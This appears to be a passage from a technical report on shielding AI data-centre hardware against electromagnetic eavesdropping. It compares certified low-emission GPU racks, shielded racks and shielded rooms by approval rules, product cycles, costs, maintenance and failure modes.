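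Germany requires proof that a federal authority needs a product before approving it, so a manufacturer can't get an AI server approved first and look for buyers afterwards. But a single public tender would be enough proof, and BSI charges nothing if a federal authority commissions the approval.

This rule cannot explain why certified AI servers are also scarce elsewhere, because Eurotempest can certify equipment for NATO and EU customers itself. The steps NSA published did not include proof of need, although the agency had to approve a proposal for each product.

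Secrecy does little to explain why specialists rarely sell these servers, since they already have access to the test criteria. It is a bigger obstacle for a server maker new to the field, which would have to either satisfy the authorities before it could learn which limits its product has to meet, or hire a specialist. Secrecy also affects private buyers, who can't check how useful a Level B certificate would be for their site or write the limits into a contract.

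A certified AI server may also be harder to sell abroad than the ordinary version. According to NSA's 2012 page, TEMPEST equipment needed an export licence from the State Department under the rules for military goods, though this rule may have changed. Approvals also do not carry over automatically from one country to another. BSI tells German agencies to check with it before they buy a device that is not on its list, especially from a foreign supplier.

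### Certification time against product generations

An approval covers one fixed configuration, so it loses commercial value when a new accelerator comes out. According to StorageReview, Supermicro already offers B200 and B300 systems, and its Rubin systems are due in 2026. NVIDIA has announced Rubin Ultra racks for the second half of 2027, so generations are roughly a year apart.

There appears to be no published figure for how long certification usually takes. The German list gives an indirect measure, because it dates each test, and nobody could have tested a graphics card in a finished computer long before the card went on sale. The last column shows how much of a 12-month product cycle would be left after the same delay:

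| Graphics card | On sale | Tested in Germany | Delay | Left of a 12-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 1660 Super | October 2019 | February 2020 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Quadro P2200 | June 2019 | February 2020 | 8 months | 4 months |
| GeForce RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | March 2020 | 18 months | None |
| Quadro P4000 | Early 2017 | August 2019 | About 30 months | None |

The shortest delay shows that a specialist can get a desktop with a new graphics card through a Zone 1 test in about four months or less. The longer delays do not prove that testing is slow, since a customer may have ordered the machine late.

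Experience with certification probably makes later approvals easier. The German list has seven Zone 1 entries from January to March 2020 for one desktop, the HP EliteDesk 800 G5, with different screens, speakers, drives and graphics cards. Each combination needed its own approval, but the same company, GBS, handled all seven.

An AI server at Level A would take longer, partly because the manufacturer may have to redesign the case and filters several times before the server passes. In the American programme, NSA had to approve the company's manufacturing process, product proposal and test plan before the company tested a production unit. If all this took a year, the certified server would go on sale at about the same time as its successor.

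Some customers would accept older hardware. In January 2020 the German armed forces' cyber-security centre tested an IBM x3650 M2, a server launched more than ten years earlier. A ministry that runs a finished model could also accept an accelerator that is a generation old. A company training frontier models usually wants the newest one, because it does more work for the same power and floor space. The product cycle is therefore a serious obstacle to selling certified servers for training, but a smaller one for servers that only run models.

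Spare parts are a problem for both groups. In Germany, once the original accelerator is no longer available, fitting a different one requires a new approval. To avoid that, a vendor would have to buy enough accelerators at the start to cover years of repairs, and these are the most expensive parts of the server.

### Why large buyers and chip makers do not push for it

Certified equipment suits customers whose computers are spread across many rooms. An embassy with one desktop in each office would otherwise have to shield every room, so buying certified desktops makes sense. An AI company has thousands of servers in one hall, and a single shielded enclosure covers all of them, including newer models installed later.

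The specialists' own products fit this pattern. For servers, Eurotempest offers 19-inch rack enclosures that shield the equipment inside, with filtered power and openings for optical fibre. The SL5 draft also asks for shielded racks. The use of shielding around the equipment is probably the strongest explanation for the lack of certified AI servers, because it would still apply if the approval rules became easier. This is an inference, though, since neither Eurotempest nor the draft gives it as a reason.

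There is even less direct evidence about chip makers' motives. NVIDIA's own certification programme tests servers for function, security and performance, but NVIDIA does not mention emissions in its description of the programme. A specialist who modifies an NVIDIA-based server has already paid for the chips, so NVIDIA earns the same from that sale without changing them. To recover the cost of designing a chip with lower emissions, NVIDIA would need new customers or a higher price, and the certified market is too small to offer much of either.

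Chip makers do not have to redesign anything for a server to be certified. All the machines on the German list use ordinary processors and graphics cards.

### The case for certifying whole racks

Rack-scale systems remove some of these obstacles. Every NVL72 rack follows the same basic NVIDIA design, whether it comes from Gigabyte, Supermicro or another company, and large customers buy many identical racks. One approval could cover far more computing power than any approval on the German list. The racks are also fully liquid-cooled, so a low-emission version need not run hotter.

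An order of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,390 NVL72 racks or 12,500 eight-GPU servers, and each unit would need a short test after the design had been approved. Assuming one test station could check a rack a day, ten stations would need about 139 days to test all the racks. If approval took four months, as it did for the GTX 1660 Super, the last rack would pass between eight and nine months after the system went on sale, just inside a one-year product cycle. A first approval at this scale would probably take much longer than four months.

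The short tests might not require new buildings. According to BSI, manufacturers usually do them right after production. A server maker that already runs each finished rack at full load before delivery would have the necessary power and cooling, but would still need measuring equipment and a site with little radio interference.

The HP c7000 entry in the German list is a small precedent, covering six blade servers together with their shared power supplies, fans and network modules. By contrast, GBS tested the compute server and storage server of an Oracle Exadata system separately in January 2020, although customers can buy the system as a complete rack. Separate testing works for servers that exchange data over a network, but not for NVL72 trays, which depend on copper links to the rest of the rack. An NVL72 approval would have to cover up to 227 kW of equipment together, as the c7000 entry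 does for its blade servers and shared components.

Certifying the rack as one device would also reduce the problem of emissions adding up, because the combined emissions of all 72 GPUs would have to stay below a single limit. The test would be harder to pass, because 72 equal but unrelated signals are together about 19 dB stronger than one.

A vendor could start with the loosest German class instead of Level A. The list includes a Zone 3 approval from November 2018 for an HP ProLiant DL580 server. If a server were confirmed to meet this class, the buyer would not need the extra 36 dB of shielding calculated for servers that have passed only a civilian test. A rack with this certificate would still need a shielded room at most sites, but the room could be simpler.

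However, the racks are less interchangeable than they look, because server makers may choose different power supplies, network cards and drives. Under BSI's rules, each combination would be a new product. NVIDIA's release of its Vera Rubin rack and tray designs in October 2026 could help if manufacturers agreed on one parts list. Customers would also have to accept that list and give up changing network cards or storage during the rack's life.

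### What would have to change

The quickest route to a certified AI rack needs no new rules. If a German federal authority issued a tender for one, a manufacturer could apply for approval, and private companies could then order the same model. Such a tender is plausible because governments are likely to want AI systems for classified work, but the authority might well shield a room instead.

Germany could create a route for private buyers with only a modest change. BSI already charges fees for approvals that no federal authority has commissioned. It could accept proof of need from an AI developer or data-centre operator and recover the cost through those fees. The three laboratories that test for Level A would need enough capacity to handle the extra work without delaying government orders.

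A civilian standard would help in more countries. With published limits, any competent laboratory could test a server, and buyers could compare products. Kuhn's proposed limits are a possible starting point, but he derived them for video signals. A standard for AI servers would also need:

- test workloads for training and for running models
- limits for signals on power cables, including those below 20 kHz
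- a method for testing a complete liquid-cooled rack
- a rule that allows equivalent replacement parts after a short test

Such a standard could begin with manufacturers publishing the measured emissions of each rack under a standard workload. A buyer could then calculate how much shielding a site needs, even without an official limit. An eavesdropper could use the same figures to work out how close to get, so some manufacturers might share them only with customers.

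Recent developments have encouraged shielding more than certification. The SL5 draft of March 2026 would create private demand for shielded racks. Because it cites the American laboratory standard, it could also be read as requiring certified servers. If a later version confirmed that reading, vendors would have their first clear reason to develop such servers for private customers. NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres could lead to official guidance for the computing equipment, but it does not create a certification scheme for emissions. Eurotempest now also offers converters and other components to vital sectors outside its usual market, and promotes them for their supply-chain security and long life. It still sells its TEMPEST products to defence and government customers.

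## Cost, upkeep and failure of the two approaches compared

A buyer of certified equipment pays a certification premium with each new generation of hardware, while a shielded room can serve several generations. How much this matters depends on the size of the premium, and the most recent published figure appears to date from 1986.

### Price evidence

*DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), by the US congressional auditor GAO, gives two estimates of the premium for protected equipment. The Air Force put it at about 25% of the equipment's price, while industry sources said protected equipment could cost more than twice as much as the ordinary version. The unit cost also depends on sales volume. Gabrielson notes that unit costs rose when US policy changed in 1988 and sales fell.

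Neither percentage necessarily applies to GPU racks. Accelerators probably make up most of a rack's price, and a specialist would not change them, so the extra metal and filters could be a much smaller share of the total than they were in a 1980s computer. But the first customers would have to pay to develop a certified 227 kW rack.

Room prices are newer, but they cover a wide range of protection. USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a budgeting tool that expired in 2014, starts from ordinary office space at $252.40 per square foot. It adds 100% of that price if a room needs shielding and 30% if it needs only sound insulation. The difference works out to $177 per square foot, or about $1,900 per square metre, in 2012 prices. The guidance gives no decibel rating for the shielding.

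Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the 2025 price of a complete SCIF, including locks and alarms, at $350 to $1,000 per square foot, or about $3,800 to $10,800 per square metre. A room that meets NSA 94-106 may cost more, because many SCIFs have much weaker shielding or none.

Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) gives $3 million as the most quoted price of a rack, and explains that this price is for the older GB200 version. The calculations below use $3 million instead of MIRI's $4 million, so they give a lower dollar cost for any percentage premium.

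| | Certified equipment | Shielded racks | Shielded room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | 25% to over 100% extra in 1986; no published figure for GPU racks | One shell per rack; no published price for a 227 kW rack | $350 to $1,000 per square foot for a whole secure facility in 2025 |
| Retesting | Every unit on delivery and after a change of parts | Every shell, especially its doors | One enclosure, with frequent door and filter checks |
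| Repair | Listed parts only, followed by a short test | Any part, but opening the rack breaks the shield | Any part, with the shield still closed |
| Hardware replacement | New approval and new premium | New shell if the size, power or cooling changes | Same room, perhaps with more filters and cooling |
| What a single fault exposes | Usually one device | One rack | Potentially everything in the room |
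| Protection against someone inside the building | Works even in the same room, within the certified limits | Works outside the closed rack | Works only outside the room |

### One rack in a shared building

Suppose a company rents space for one $3 million rack and keeps it for four years. It could buy a certified version, if one existed, or build a shielded room of 20 square metres. The assumptions for the room are:

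- It costs $32,000 per square metre, about three times the top of the 2025 range, to allow for 100 dB of attenuation and large power filters.
- Upkeep costs 5% of the construction price each year.
- The room has no value to the company when the lease ends.

The room then costs $640,000 to build and $128,000 to maintain, or $768,000 in total. That is almost the same as the extra $750,000 a certified rack would cost at the Air Force's 25% premium. At a 100% premium, the rack would cost an extra $3 million. If the company stays for eight years and replaces the rack once, the room costs $448,000 per rack, and the premium at which the two options cost the same falls from about 26% to 15%.

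This comparison leaves out the cost of developing and approving the certified design. If we assume that cost is $5 million and the company is the only customer, the shielded room would be far cheaper. Certified equipment suits a single small installation only if other buyers share that cost, as they do for certified desktops.

A shielded rack would cost less than either approach if its shell cost less than about $750,000 over the four years. This seems likely, since MIRI estimates that a weaker enclosure around eight racks would cost at most $150,000. The shell also needs less floor space than a room, and the company may be able to take it when it moves.

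### A hall of 100 racks

Now suppose a company fills a hall of 500 square metres with 100 racks and replaces them all every four years. At the same price per square metre, the shielding costs $16 million to build and $0.8 million a year to maintain. The break-even premium is:

p = (R + M · Y · G) / (N · C · G)

Here R is the construction cost, M the yearly upkeep, Y the years per generation, G the number of generations, N the number of racks and C the price of a rack. The premium p includes everything extra that a certified rack costs, such as retests. The calculated totals are:

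| Generations | Room and upkeep | Certified racks at 25% extra | Certified racks at 100% extra | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 years) | $19.2 million | $75 million | $300 million | 6.4%, or $192,000 per rack |
| 2 (8 years) | $22.4 million | $150 million | $600 million | 3.7%, or $112,000 per rack |
| 3 (12 years) | $25.6 million | $225 million | $900 million | 2.8%, or $85,000 per rack |

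If the 25% premium did apply to GPU racks, the shielded room would be cheaper even within the first generation of racks. Over two generations, it would be cheaper than certified racks as long as construction cost less than $107 million.

However, the room may need a refit for the next generation of servers. A hundred racks of 227 kW need about 23 MW, while a hundred of the 600 kW racks announced for 2027 would need 60 MW. The room would then need 19 sets of the largest filters Currie's company makes, instead of 7. If the refit cost another $8 million, the break-even premium over two generations would rise from 3.7% to 5.1%.

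Certified racks could still be the cheaper option if the premium depends on the metalwork and testing rather than the price of the chips. Over two generations, the vendor would have a budget of $112,000 per rack. A $5 million approval project for each generation would use $50,000 of that, leaving $62,000 for parts, assembly and retests, which is tight but might be enough. If ten customers of the same size bought the same design, the approval would cost each of them $5,000 per rack.

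### Upkeep and retests

Certified racks need the most retesting. Under BSI's conditions, 100 racks that each need two replacement trays a year would need 900 short tests over four years, including an initial test of each rack. A $3 million rack that lasts four years costs about $2,050 a day, so if each test takes a day, the idle time alone costs about $1.8 million.

The NSA 94-106 acceptance test for a shielded hall 25 metres long, 20 metres wide and 5 metres high requires at least 1,100 readings. Later checks can be much shorter. *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance* (1990), a chapter of a US Army Corps of Engineers manual, explains that routine tests only have to detect changes from the original results. It describes how SAFEGUARD, a US missile-defence programme, tested its shields at two frequencies, 200 kHz and 3 GHz. Testing this hall at those frequencies, in the same locations as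 the acceptance test, would take about 170 readings.

Doors need the most regular attention. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988) calls them the weakest link in the shielding. It recommends maintaining knife-edge doors about once a month, and cites a 1983 Army study in which some doors lost as much as 15 dB of shielding in four months. After a 15 dB loss, a door that started 10 dB above its room's rating would be 5 dB below it. Sliding doors that seal with compressed air have no metal fingers to wear out, but they take seven seconds or more to open, which may tempt staff to leave them open.

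An operator with a hundred two-door shielded racks has 200 doors to maintain. The door contacts should wear more slowly if staff rarely open the doors, but someone still has to check more than a kilometre of seal.

The type of construction also affects upkeep. According to *Design and Specification Process*, another chapter of the Corps manual, bolted rooms cost less to build than welded ones but more over their lives. The chapter therefore advises against them for protection against nuclear pulses, though it accepts them for low-level TEMPEST shielding.

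Operators may also skip the tests. According to GAO, an Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspections. Operators have many more chances to fall behind with an approach that needs 900 tests.

### How each approach fails

Most of these faults do not affect the computers, so the operator has to look for them:

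| Fault | What it exposes | How the operator can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Worn gasket or loose screw on a certified rack | One rack | Inspection, torque check or short test |
| Unapproved part in a certified rack | One rack | Comparison with the approved parts list |
| Design fault or bad batch of gaskets | Every affected certified rack | Tests of production units |
| Open door on a shielded rack | One rack | Door switch and alarm |
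| Propped door in a shielded room | Every rack in the room | Door switch and alarm |
| Worn contacts on a room door | Every rack, though less severely | Inspection and leak test |
| Failed filter capacitor | Every rack on that supply | Sometimes only a filter test |
| Unapproved cable hole in a room | Every rack | Inspection and leak test |

Filter failures are the hardest to notice. A capacitor that fails as a short circuit disrupts the supply, so staff soon find out, but if it fails as an open circuit, the power keeps flowing and the filter blocks less of the unwanted signal. The operator therefore has to test the filters on a schedule.

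Some facilities have built-in equipment for finding leaks in the shield. *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance* describes three wire loops around a building that transmit at a fixed frequency while staff measure the field at set points inside. For a shielded rack, the loops can go outside and a small sensor inside, so nobody has to open the door to test the shield. An AI company should also test near 5 GHz, because a low-frequency test could miss a narrow gap that leaks GPU signals.

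Simpler checks help between tests. Gnecco, in *Building a Shielded Room Is Not Construction 101*, recommends looking for broken or dirty door contacts and tightening loose bolts, and describes a quick leak test with a mobile phone. If the phone still works inside the closed room, the room has a serious leak, but a lost signal does not prove that the room provides 100 dB of shielding.

A fault in one certified rack exposes less hardware than a fault in a shielded room, but it may expose just as much secret information. If every rack runs a copy of the same model, an eavesdropper needs only one of them. If each of 100 racks has an independent 1% chance of an undetected fault at any moment, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A shielded room has fewer parts that can fail, and staff can monitor its doors continuously.

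Certified racks can also fail together. In the American programme that Gabrielson describes, manufacturers had to test production units at random. A fault could lead to a recall, and the manufacturer had 90 days to correct it. An operator with 100 identical racks could therefore run all of them with the same fault for three months, unless it switched them off or had a second layer of protection.

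### Sites that favour certified equipment

Certified equipment makes most sense where the buyer cannot control or rebuild the surroundings. A tenant may not be allowed to weld steel to the walls, and usually cannot take a shielded room along when the lease ends. NSA guidance from 1995 allows Level I equipment with adequate internal filters to use the ordinary black power supply, which helps in a building with shared wiring.

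The saving may not apply to a tenant that handles US intelligence. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) says that the revised ICD 705 requires shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild. Certified computers alone would not meet the shielding requirement.

Mobile use is another strong case for certified equipment, because the distance to an eavesdropper changes as a vehicle or temporary headquarters moves. A small certified server could move between sites without a new shielded room at each one. A shielded shelter is the alternative if the equipment is too large or varied to certify.

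The clearest reason to stop the signal at the device is that an eavesdropper may be inside the building. A certified rack limits what a receiver hidden beside it can pick up, and the shielded racks that Thiergart and colleagues require offer similar protection when closed.

### Sites that favour a shielded room

A shielded room makes more sense when a fleet is large, is replaced often or mixes different hardware. *EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts* (1990), also from the Corps manual, recommends shielding individual components only if they are far apart or make up a small part of a building. It describes component shielding as inflexible, very expensive and hard to maintain, and warns that the equipment is exposed during servicing. The criticism covers small enclosures as well as shielded equipment, so it also applies to shielded racks.

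A shielded room could also save an AI company months, because builders can start on it before the buyer has chosen the computers. A specialist cannot finish a certified rack until the final hardware is available.

Gabrielson is more favourable to shielded racks. He says the most effective approach for large systems is to put groups of ordinary equipment in shielded racks joined by shielded cables, as long as the doors stay closed. His examples include ships and aircraft, where a separate shielded hall is rarely practical. The Corps manual's argument is stronger for a purpose-built AI data centre.

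Shielded rooms are least suitable where there are many copper connections. An air base's operations room may have hundreds of cables, and Anderson's *Side Channels* says that filtering them all and keeping red and black equipment apart can cost millions. An AI hall can avoid much of this cost by using optical fibre, which *In Compliance Magazine* recommends as a cheaper alternative to data filters.

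The NSA considered whole-facility power filters expensive and generally less effective than filters at each cabinet or device, partly because high currents can saturate the inductors in a facility filter. A shielded room may therefore save money on walls and doors but still need some filtering at the racks.

### Modest suppression with modest shielding

Because decibels at the device can replace decibels at the wall, a buyer can also split the work between them. For 100 racks on a site with 20 metres to the street, the shielding needed depends on what each complete rack emits. These calculated figures assume that the racks run in step and their powers add, which makes the signal 20 dB stronger than from one rack:

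| What the operator knows about each rack | Room shielding needed |
|---|---|
| It meets the civilian Class B limit | 90 dB |
| It meets the German Zone 3 class | 54 dB |
| It meets the German Zone 2 class | 34 dB |

A bolted room that provides 50 dB would be enough for the Zone 2 racks, with 16 dB to spare for wear. For an existing building, Gabrielson suggests adding several thin layers of shielding, such as foil-covered drywall, at successive walls.

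Some racks might need little modification. Anderson reports in *Side Channels* that commercial equipment tends to meet Zone 2 when tested, while particularly noisy items fall into Zone 3. This may not hold for a GPU rack with 72 accelerators, because together they emit much more than one does.

To see when the combination saves money, assume that the modest room costs half as much to build and maintain as the full one. Over two generations, it would cost $11.2 million instead of $22.4 million, a saving of $56,000 for each of the 200 racks. The combination is then cheaper than either approach alone if two conditions hold:

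- Testing the racks and adding any modest suppression costs less than $56,000 per rack.
- Full certification would cost at least $56,000 more per rack than this modest treatment.

In this calculation, racks that meet Zone 2 emit 56 dB less than the Class B limit allows, so the combination also limits the damage if a door is propped open. An operator could get part of this benefit cheaply by testing one rack of each model before designing the room. GAO reports one case in which a contractor was ordered to build an enclosure costing at least $500,000. After an evaluation, officials accepted other measures that cost about $90,000.
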